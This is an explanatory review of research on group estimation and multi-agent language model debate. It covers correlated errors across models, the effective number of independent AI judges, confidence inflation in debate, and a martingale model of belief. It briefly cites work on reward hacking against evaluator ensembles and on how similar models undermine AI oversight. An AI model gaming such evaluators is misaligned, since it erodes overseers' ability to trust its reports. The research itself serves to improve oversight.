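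Suppose a job will take 30 days. One team estimates 10, 22, 24 and 24 days, for an average of 20. Three of the four estimates are above the average, so an influential member will probably pull the team toward the truth. Another team estimates 10, 12, 14 and 34 days, for an average of 17.5. Only one estimate is above that average, so an influential member will probably make the team more optimistic. The first team is therefore more likely to benefit from discussion, even though all its members are too optimistic.

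Becker and colleagues tested this idea on data from four earlier experiments, including the one by Lorenz and colleagues, and on a new experiment. Discussion helped or hurt depending on the first estimates, while exchanging only numbers had a more stable effect. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues found a related pattern in four datasets with 2,885 participants. Concentrating influence in a few people reduced error when the first estimates included a long tail of very high numbers, and increased it otherwise.

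But this model leaves out one of the main benefits of discussion. It treats a revised estimate as a weighted average of the first ones, so the group's estimate can never fall outside their range. Yet Group D in the Norwegian software experiment settled on a figure higher than any of its members' first estimates. To correct an error that every member shares, a group usually needs new information or a new way of working out the answer.

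Questions that mislead people are a problem even for anonymous groups. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of Delphi and found that accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer a question confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had said they were undecided. This fits Koriat's finding that confident people mislead their partners on questions most people get wrong.

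### Teams that discuss their forecasts

Some of the best evidence for group discussion comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The project took part in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Tetlock and Mellers randomly assigned volunteers to forecast world events alone or in online teams. Team members shared information and discussed their reasoning, but each gave their own probability. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports that teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals in the first year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) found that teamwork improved both calibration and discrimination.

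Heath and Gonzalez found no such gains for sports predictions. One likely reason is that the tournament forecasters could research a question, update their forecasts as news came in, and see their Brier scores, which gave them more to tell each other and a clearer record of their mistakes. But the 23% figure is a comparison with individuals, so on its own it doesn't show that discussion was better than averaging the same number of independent forecasts.

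The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines this kind of discussion with Delphi's private answers. Experts research a question and make a private estimate, then see the others' anonymous estimates and discuss the differences. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and a coordinator combines the second estimates mathematically. Unlike a committee, the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

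Other studies compare discussion directly with pooled answers. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), existing work groups forecast sales using four procedures, including Delphi and consensus. All four were more accurate than averaging the members' biased first forecasts. Dezecache and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *Democratic Forecast* that small groups predicted future events better than individuals and crowds did.

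The psychologist Tom Stafford describes an even stronger result in a newsletter, *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a live crowd of more than 5,000 people estimation questions and had some of them briefly discuss the questions in groups of five. Stafford reports that discussion gave better answers than any method of combining individual ones. Averaging the answers from just four groups was more accurate than averaging thousands of individual answers. The groups hadn't talked to each other, so their errors could still partly cancel out. A later preprint attributes the benefit of discussion to groups breaking a problem into parts, which would give them a better method as well as more estimates.

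Discussion doesn't always make groups more accurate. *Wise Teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) studied 969 face-to-face discussions among 211 teams. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make their answers more accurate, but its effects were mixed. It was more likely to help when the members who knew more were also more confident beforehand, because groups tend to listen to their most confident members.

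### The conditions for useful discussion

These results suggest that discussion is most useful when members have different information and their confidence reflects what they know. Private first answers preserve those differences until the group can use them, and private final answers let members who still disagree say so. Regular scoring may help people learn when to be confident. Agreement after discussion is weak evidence of accuracy, so it's better to judge a group's uncertainty from its members' ranges and its past record.

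None of this guarantees that a group will notice a bias that all its members share. The members of Kahneman's textbook team wrote down private estimates, which is the first step of a Delphi exercise. Sending them the median would probably just have drawn those estimates closer together. Further rounds would have helped only if someone had asked the members how long similar teams had taken.

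## How independent are the errors of different language models?

Developers often build groups from different companies' models, hoping that the models will make different mistakes. But these companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so the models may share mistakes before any discussion begins.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, most of them from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by both being right. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options.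 On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 7 points on Hugging Face and 2 points on Helm, after adjusting for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than an average pair, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 14 points on Helm.

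Random picking may be too low a baseline for how often capable models agree when both are wrong. If two models each rule out the same two absurd options on a four-option question, then guess between the right answer and the remaining wrong one, they will choose the same answer whenever both are wrong, even though they share no misconception beyond finding that option plausible.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all questions and corrects for accuracy:

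similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would match, either because both are right or because both choose the same wrong option. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would match 65.3% of the time by chance. If they agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is 0.42. For two models that are each right half the time, chance agreement is 33.3%, so the same 80% agreement gives a similarity of 0.70. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so an option chosen with 51% probability counts differently from one chosen with 99%.

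Goel and his co-authors sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of the trend. But the similarity measure assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so some of the trend could still come from wrong options that are more plausible than others.

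### Do newer models still share errors?

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that the models hadn't seen or a ruling issued after their training, so better reasoning wouldn't have fixed every shared error.

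*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Three frontier models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Five small open-weight models (which anyone can download), each tested with two prompts, were far less accurate, and their errors were less correlated, at 0.21. In pairs of one frontier model and one small model, the errors had a correlation of 0.07.

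Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the 0.56. Suppose 3% of the key is wrong and two models each make independent mistakes on 5% of questions. The key will mark both models wrong on most of the mislabelled questions, so each will appear about 92% accurate and their errors will appear to have a correlation of 0.33. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves more generally that, for numerical scores, independent noise in a shared reference can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share.

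Models can also share errors mainly for reasons other than a faulty answer key. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities with a known value. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied almost independently around its average error on that question. Averaging these answers would leave that average error in place, and other models share much of it.

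Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In a pool of 15 models, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average error correlations of 0.53 within developers and 0.46 across them on a mix of benchmarks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why even a larger drop in correlation may not matter much. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

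chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each misjudge 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (r) from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share they both misjudge from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but halving both error rates cuts it to 4.2%. Gorbett et al. used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. When they paired models from different families, r fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

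### A correlation of 0.77 between forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, averaging 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

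Any two forecasters' errors on a question have the same sign, even if the forecasters have nothing in common, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose one forecaster says 45% and another says 58%. If the event happens, their errors are −55 and −42 points. If it doesn't, they are +45 and +58.

If two forecasters' numbers are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, the correlation between their errors is:

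r = outcome variance / (outcome variance + forecast variance)

When half the events happen, the outcome variance is 0.25. If two forecasters' estimates vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points (a variance of 0.01), their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. Even if two people pick random numbers between 0% and 100%, their errors have a correlation of 0.75, because the variance of those numbers is 1/12.

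Random numbers would produce a correlation close to 0.77, so the figure isn't evidence by itself that the models share a flaw. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research, but that comparison is fair only if the human errors came from the same or very similar questions.

Comparing the forecasts directly is more informative, because the outcome cancels when one model's error is subtracted from another's. Spiro's published scores imply that the difference between two models' forecasts had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points, which is a lot of disagreement for models that were effectively one forecaster. The scores also imply that averaging the three forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the best model's 0.161 and the average model's 0.175.

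*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen et al., 2026) compared models' forecasts on 113 questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. Although Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy among the five models tested, removing it from the best team of five forecasts reduced the team's accuracy more than removing any other model did. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

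### The bias toward "Yes"

Spiro's stronger evidence of a shared error is that the models' forecasts were too high on average, GPT-4o's by 12 points, Claude's by 7 and Gemini's by 14. The correlation doesn't measure this bias because its calculation first subtracts each model's average error. If every model added 20 points to every forecast, the correlation would stay the same.

Luck is also a much weaker explanation for the bias. Chance pushes errors up on some questions and down on others, so over 568 separate questions it would typically shift the average error by only about 2 points. Averaging the three models' forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

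The bias may come from models forecasting 50% when they have little information, rather than from a preference for the word "yes". If only 35% of the events happen, those forecasts will be 15 points too high on average. This fits Spiro's finding that events the models gave a probability near 50% usually happened less often than that. The bias isn't necessarily optimism either, since "yes" could mean a peace treaty or a war.

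A group of models can share a bias on one set of questions and have offsetting biases on another. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewording neutral English questions as yes-or-no questions made all the tested models answer "no" more often. By contrast, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no".

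Spiro's models may also have learned some of the outcomes in training, because Spiro asked them in 2025 about events going back to 2019. Excluding the 27% of questions that all three models answered correctly with extreme confidence left the average correlation at 0.78. But this filter can also remove easy questions and miss outcomes that only one model had learned. Such leaks can distort results considerably. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), the apparent advantage of frontier models over smaller ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions resolved after all the models' training had ended.

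### How many independent members is a group worth?

Researchers often turn an average correlation into an effective number of independent members:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of members and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of the group's average error, which is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n if each member's error has variance σ². The effective number of members is the number of independent members whose average error would have the same variance.

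Three members with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or 1.18, independent members. Spiro gives about 1.3, which is the limit for an infinitely large group (1/0.77). Nine members would be worth 1.26. For forecasts, however, this number depends on both how similar the members are and how unpredictable the events are. Three people who picked their forecasts at random would be worth only 1.2 by this formula, even though they are completely independent.

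Right-or-wrong answers don't have this built-in correlation, because two people who guess at random are wrong on unrelated sets of questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

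| Average error correlation | Three members | Nine members | Limit for a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | None |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A majority vote of Kohli's nine models was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model. In a simulation of judges with the same error patterns but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. This matters because people who use panels of AI judges often treat unanimity as near-proof.

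The effective number of votes stayed between about 1.9 and 2.5 across other datasets and prompts. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Ambiguous sentences don't seem to explain the result, since the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but those panels had ten members, and the answer key was the majority view of human annotators.

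A higher effective number of independent judges doesn't guarantee a more accurate group. Hossain and colleagues found an effective number of 3.8 for a group of six frontier models and five small ones, compared with 1.4 for a group of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. But the three-model group's majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, and the larger group's was right 91.5% of the time.

The average correlation also does not always show how often every model fails at once. Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that every model missed the same 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the exact gap is uncertain. No vote among the models could have picked the right answer to those problems, because none of them had given it.

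## Do language models grow more confident as they talk, and have they earned it?

Models that share an error can agree on a wrong answer before they talk. Discussion might expose the error or make the models more confident in it. To find out which, researchers in most experiments ask each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer, then compare the figures from round to round.

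A rise in confidence means little unless we compare it with the change in accuracy and with what the same models do when they reconsider alone.

### Does stated confidence rise?

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Priya Pitre and colleagues had groups of language models debate 7,300 tasks in subjects such as finance, medicine, ethics and coding. The groups usually had three, five or seven members, drawn from open-weight models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. On most tasks, each member first answered alone and stated its confidence. Members then read one another's answers, confidence figures and explanations and revised their own, repeating this until they agreed or had completed five rounds.

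Average confidence rose by 10.5 percentage points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. Groups with wrong answers finished at 89% confidence, close to the 93% of groups with right answers.

Wrong groups gained more confidence during discussion than right groups, but most of the difference could simply reflect their lower starting point, which left them more room to rise. If all the averages cover the same debates, subtracting the gains from the final figures puts first-round confidence at about 88% for right groups and 79% for wrong groups. Right groups then gained 45% of the 12 points left before 100%, while wrong groups gained 50% of their remaining 21 points.

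A rise in confidence among groups that end up wrong doesn't prove that discussion misled them. Suppose a group starts at 50% confidence, learns something useful and ends at 80%, and is perfectly calibrated at both points. It will still be wrong a fifth of the time, and its confidence will have risen by 30 points in each of those cases.

Accuracy seems to have risen more than confidence during discussion. Pitre and colleagues also counted how often the first-round majority and the final answer were right. Their counts imply that accuracy rose from about 39% to 56%, while average confidence rose from about 84% to 91%. By this rough estimate, the groups were overconfident by 45 points before discussion and 36 points after it, which is still extreme.

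Part of that improvement is doubtful. On medical questions, the first-round majority was right 7% of the time and the final answer 63%. That jump is so large that it may come more from how the researchers recorded first answers than from discussion. On ethics questions, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. No group reconsidered its answers without its members communicating, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from discussion.

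Longer debates don't reliably improve accuracy. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy tended to fluctuate or level off over successive rounds, and on one set of mathematics problems it fell slightly after the first few. If models keep growing more confident in later rounds, gains in accuracy probably don't justify the increase.

Confidence doesn't always rise. It fell by a few points in the panels of AI judges tested in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

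### What happens without the conversation?

Bertalanič and Fortuna had ten copies of a model revise their answers twice, either in debate or in isolation. Both conditions used the same kind of revision prompt and ended with a vote among the copies, so any difference in results should come from what the copies read.

Comparing debate with isolated revision can change the interpretation of a result. On arithmetic problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B copies that agreed on the leading answer rose from 58% to 84% over the course of debate. When copies revised their answers alone, the share reached 73%, so more than half of the increase came from trying the problem again rather than from conformity.

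On the science and logic questions, agreement between copies rose only slightly during debate, from 87% to 90%. In the control, where copies revised alone, it fell to 82%, so debate kept the copies closer together than they would have been on their own.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) makes a similar separation for individual changes of answer. In 1,923 cases, a model changed its answer on reflection alone. In another 960, the model kept its answer on reflection but switched after learning its peers' answer but not their reasons. Without the reflection step, all 2,883 changes could easily have looked like the influence of the group.

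The table compares agreement with accuracy in all six of Bertalanič and Fortuna's main tests. People often treat agreement as a probability, though it isn't one, and the difference between the two columns shows how far doing so would mislead them.

| Model and questions | Revised alone: agreement | Revised alone: accuracy of vote | Gap (points) | Debate: agreement | Debate: accuracy of vote | Gap (points) |
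|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 73.0% | 61.0% | 12.0 | 83.5% | 58.8% | 24.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 55.2% | 48.3% | 6.9 | 42.3% | 20.7% | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 46.5% | 41.0% | 5.5 | 67.6% | 39.3% | 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 81.7% | 66.7% | 15.0 | 90.1% | 60.7% | 29.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B, science and logic | 84.1% | 65.3% | 18.8 | 83.5% | 62.0% | 21.5 |
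| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 64.0% | 47.7% | 16.3 | 79.6% | 45.0% | 34.6 |

The gap between agreement and accuracy was larger after debate in every test. For Qwen and Llama, agreement rose while accuracy slipped. Ministral's copies agreed much less after debate on arithmetic and slightly less on the other tests, but their accuracy fell further.

The effect seems to come from the other copies' answers rather than the longer prompt. When copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, they agreed about as much as copies revising alone, and in all six tests the gap was smaller than after debate.

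Debate changed stated confidence by less than 2 points in either direction compared with revising alone, and debating copies were more overconfident in only three of the six tests. The most extreme result was Ministral's on arithmetic, where debating copies stated 98.1% confidence on average but were individually right only 14.4% of the time. Copies revising alone stated 97.9% and were right 37.3% of the time. Debate made this group far more overconfident by lowering its accuracy while barely changing its confidence.

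The confidence figures had almost no room to rise, because between 79% and 96% of them, depending on the model, were already exactly 100 before any discussion. They therefore can't show whether members grew surer as they talked, so agreement is the more informative measure for these models.

Most of these tests also used only 100 questions, each run three times. Llama's small drops in accuracy on both sets of questions could have been due to chance, but its increase in agreement was much larger than the margins of error.

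### Does confidence still point to the right answers?

Inflated confidence can still be useful if it separates right answers from wrong ones, because people can correct for the inflation.

In the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, the difference in confidence between right and wrong groups shrank from about 9 points to 4. This doesn't necessarily make confidence less useful. If every group moved halfway from its starting confidence to 100%, the differences between groups would halve but their order would stay the same, and so would AUROC, which depends only on that order. But someone reading the figures might find it harder to distinguish 93% from 89% than 88% from 79%.

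Bertalanič and Fortuna also found, in all six tests, that the gap in confidence between right and wrong copies was smaller after debate than after isolated revision. For Qwen on the science and logic questions, it was 1.4 points after debate and 4.2 after isolated revision. They attribute this to copies adopting one another's answers, but in their control, copies that read unrelated reasoning also had a smaller gap than copies revising alone in all six tests, and by about as much. Any long block of added text, relevant or not, may make these models' confidence less informative.

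A stronger model gave a more favourable result. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, set up panels of three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat to decide whether a text supported a claim. Ji told one copy to look for unsupported claims, another to accept reasonable paraphrases and inferences, and the third to check that the text covered every detail. The copies judged 1,950 examples separately, then read one another's arguments and judged the examples again.

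The members' confidence became slightly better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.535 to 0.606, but it was still poor. Verdicts with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, less often than those with 60–70% confidence, which were right 63% of the time.

Members' confidence after discussion correlated much more strongly with their earlier confidence (0.69) than with correctness (0.10). Members that began confident usually stayed confident. They also had little reason to become more confident, since they all had the same text and their second-round arguments mostly resembled what the panel had already said.

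These figures have two possible weaknesses. If they combine all six sets of examples, some of the poor discrimination could come from differences between the sets. The panel was right 85% of the time on one set and about half the time on another, so a model that was equally confident on both would look badly calibrated overall even if its confidence was informative within each. Ji also compared the panel with a different model, GPT-5 mini, and did not have a copy of GPT-5.5 Chat reconsider alone, so the small gain in discrimination might have come from a second look.

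### Opponents who both expect to win

The clearest rise in confidence comes from a different kind of debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue for or against policy proposals in 60 debates. Each model gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

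Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to 100 and average 50. Overconfidence can therefore be measured without knowing which side deserved to win, which is useful because the AI judges in the study often disagreed about the winner. Debaters' average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches, 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 at the end. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished with bets above 75.

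A high bet might be reasonable against a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves and told them in the prompt that their opponent was equally capable. Bets still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, bets rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

That last result is a little less striking than it seems. The opening average of 50.0 included bets ranging from 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 for GPT-4o mini. Moving the models that started below 50 up to 50 would raise the average by about 2 points. The other 5 points of the increase would still be a mistake, and most of the increase came between the opening speech and the rebuttal.

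The timing of the bets may have contributed. Each model bet after writing its speech for the round but before seeing its opponent's, so it always judged a debate in which it had seen one more speech from its own side than from the other. This could make its case look stronger than it was, although a careful debater would allow for the imbalance. Heath and Gonzalez found similarly that people grew more confident when they built a case for a choice on their own.

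This may not apply to groups that are trying to find the right answer, because believing that one will win an argument differs from believing that one is right. A lawyer can be confident of winning for a client she thinks is probably guilty. A model assigned to oppose a policy can likewise rate itself likely to win while giving the policy a good chance of working.

The debaters also couldn't change sides. In multi-agent debate, a member that is given a good objection can switch to the other answer and be confident in that instead, but a debater with an assigned side can only lower its bet. Two members of a group without assigned sides can also both be perfectly calibrated when each is 83% sure of the same answer, whereas two opponents can't both be when each is 83% sure of winning.

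These bets show that models can become more confident after receiving counterarguments, even when the logic of the situation rules that out, but members of an ordinary group might not do the same with their answers. Prompting models to consider why their opponent might win also reduced the rise in bets to only 3 points.

### When discussion repairs a confident error

Discussion can also correct answers that a model was very sure of. Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, tested pairs of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pairs, made up of Qwen3-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size, answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect.

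One question was whether talent affects how hard students at elite institutions work, given a correlation of −0.66 between talent and hard work among them. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because the correlation was large. Qwen3 pointed out that the institutions admit people for either talent or effort, so admitted students with less talent tend to work harder. This selection alone can produce the correlation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this and correctly changed its answer to no.

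In each debate, one model answered first and the other criticised its reasoning. If they disagreed, the first model could defend or revise its answer, and the second could then respond. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. On the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different, the gains were about 9 and 12 points.

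In 577 cases, the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. This is strong evidence that discussion can correct highly confident errors. The count alone doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the confident errors that survived and the right answers that debate changed to wrong ones. On questions where the models initially disagreed, debate corrected far more answers than it made wrong.

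Deferring to the stronger model, Qwen3, could have raised DeepSeek-R1's score, but it can't explain all of the improvement. If DeepSeek-R1 had always copied Qwen3's first answer, it would have scored about 84%, and Qwen3 wouldn't have improved at all. Both models finished above Qwen3's initial score, so each must have been selective about adopting the other's answer at least some of the time.

Confidence rose here too. Models that changed their answer often became much more confident in the new one, and those that defended their answer didn't become less confident after hearing the criticism. Before the debate, the models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so high confidence was a poor reason to trust an answer. They were also more likely to give way to a more confident opponent, which helps only if the more confident model is usually right.

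Some of the accuracy gain might again have come from a second look, since neither model revised alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna did include that control when they tested a few other groups, and found two cases in which debate came out ahead:

- Ten copies of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 90% on the science and logic questions after debate and 87% after revising alone. On arithmetic, debate was slightly worse, at 72.0% compared with 73.6%.
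- A mixed group of Llama and Ministral copies scored 62% on arithmetic after debate and 50% after revising alone. On the science and logic questions, it scored 48% after debate and 54.5% alone.

Each test used only 100 questions, so the 3-point gain could easily be chance. The 12-point gain is less likely to be chance, but the same group lost 6.5 points on the other questions. Using different models or better reasoners sometimes helps discussion correct errors, but not reliably.

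The reasoning copies were also nearly unanimous after debate, with about 98% agreeing on the leading answer on both sets of questions. Their accuracy was 8 points lower than their agreement on science and logic, and about 26 points lower on arithmetic. The same level of agreement could therefore accompany fairly accurate answers or answers that were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

### Would stronger models behave differently?

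Most of this evidence comes from models that are small, old or both. Prasad and Nguyen ran their debates in early 2025 with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Even experiments with newer systems often use the cheaper versions. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), for example, used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Ji's panel of GPT-5.5 Chat copies is the closest to a test of frontier models, but its evidence is about discrimination, not whether average confidence rose.

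Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their arithmetic test with Qwen2.5-32B, 96.5% of copies agreed after debate, but the vote was right only 58.6% of the time. When copies revised alone, agreement was 79.3% and accuracy was 63.0%. The gap between agreement and accuracy was 38 points after debate and 16 after revising alone, both larger than for the 7B version. However, the 32B model is still modest by current standards, and the test had only 100 questions.

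Stronger models are better at judging their own answers when they work alone. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the larger model in a generation consistently had a better (lower) Brier score than the smaller one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time. More reasoning generally helped too. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and 0.117 at its standard one.

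Newer models tend to be less overconfident, but the improvement is uneven. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at coding tasks before attempting them. Overconfidence fell steadily across successive Claude models. Several frontier models also learned to be less overconfident, though all remained overconfident to some degree. Flash-Lite scored poorly despite its recent release.

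It's hard to know how far any of this carries over to groups. A model may judge its own work well and still give too much weight to three copies that repeat its reasoning. A better-calibrated model should start out less overconfident, but that doesn't determine how it will respond when other models agree with it.

The confidence that models state also doesn't always match their own reasoning. When Prasad and Nguyen's debaters wrote a numerical estimate in their private notes, the bet that followed was inconsistent with it in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the set-up. Some of the confidence that Vamosi and Forkert recorded may have come from their instruction to the first speaker to be more self-confident, which they gave because the models tended to doubt themselves and take too long.

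Many models also use very little of the confidence scale. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, members' average stated confidence before discussion was 99.5% when they were right and 97.2% when they were wrong. About 75% of their answers were right, so they were already overconfident by about 24 points. A second measure, called implicit confidence, averaged 91.7% for right answers and 87.1% for wrong ones, which leaves more room to detect a rise.

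Strong models' stated confidence may also have more room to rise. *ConfidenceBench* found that the best models were underconfident on questions nobody could know the answer to. They stated 25%, the figure the test assigned to "I don't know", even though their guesses were right considerably more often. A group that starts out underconfident could become more confident and better calibrated at the same time, and the rise in its confidence would be easy to see.

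## Why does discussion harden an error the models share?

Several of the groups described above agreed more after debate without becoming more accurate. Members may have counted the same evidence more than once, because the others' replies repeated each member's own answer back to it. They may also have conformed, changing their answers only because others disagreed. Discussion might also have added very little, since models with the same training may reach the same wrong answer separately. A mathematical model can show how repeated counting works, but separating conformity from common training requires experiments that control what each member sees.

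### A debate in which nobody learns anything

In *Debate or Vote*, Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li describe each member's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. A member with a count of 2 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one gives the right answer 40% of the time. In each round, each member reads the group's latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching count for each one.

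Suppose five identical copies start with these counts. Each copy then reads, on average, two right answers and three wrong ones. Its counts grow to 4 and 6, but its belief in the right answer stays at 40%.

The same thing happens with any starting counts. Let n be a member's total count, p its belief in the right answer, and m the number of answers it reads. Its count for the right answer is np. If the average belief of the members it reads is also p, it will read mp right answers on average, so:

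expected new belief = (np + mp) / (n + m) = p

The belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. It can still change in individual debates. In the example, one round raises it in 32% of debates, lowers it in 34% and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The gains and losses cancel out on average, so debate gives no reliable improvement.

The table follows the example through three rounds in which the copies read exactly the average mix of answers.

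| Rounds completed | Count for right answer | Count for wrong answer | Belief in right answer | Standard deviation | Belief after reading five more answers, all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 40% | 0.20 | 70% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 0.15 | 60% |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 40% | 0.12 | 55% |
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 0.11 | 52% |

The member's belief in the right answer stays at 40%, but it becomes much harder to correct. The standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/(n + 1)), measures how uncertain a member is about the right probabilities. At the start, five right answers would raise the member's belief in the right answer to 70%, well above its belief in the wrong one. After three rounds, five right answers would barely raise it above the belief in the wrong one.

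The discussion gives the copies no new information about the question, because every answer they read was a random draw from counts they already had. But they treat each answer as a new observation, so 15 answers raise their total count from 5 to 20. Multiplying the members' odds again in a second round also counts old evidence as new.

Reading this as overconfidence is an inference from Choi, Zhu and Li's model, since they don't discuss confidence. The inference holds if a member's certainty depends on its total count. If a member instead stated its belief in the wrong answer as its confidence, its confidence would be 60% before the debate and average 60% after it, and only its resistance to new evidence would grow.

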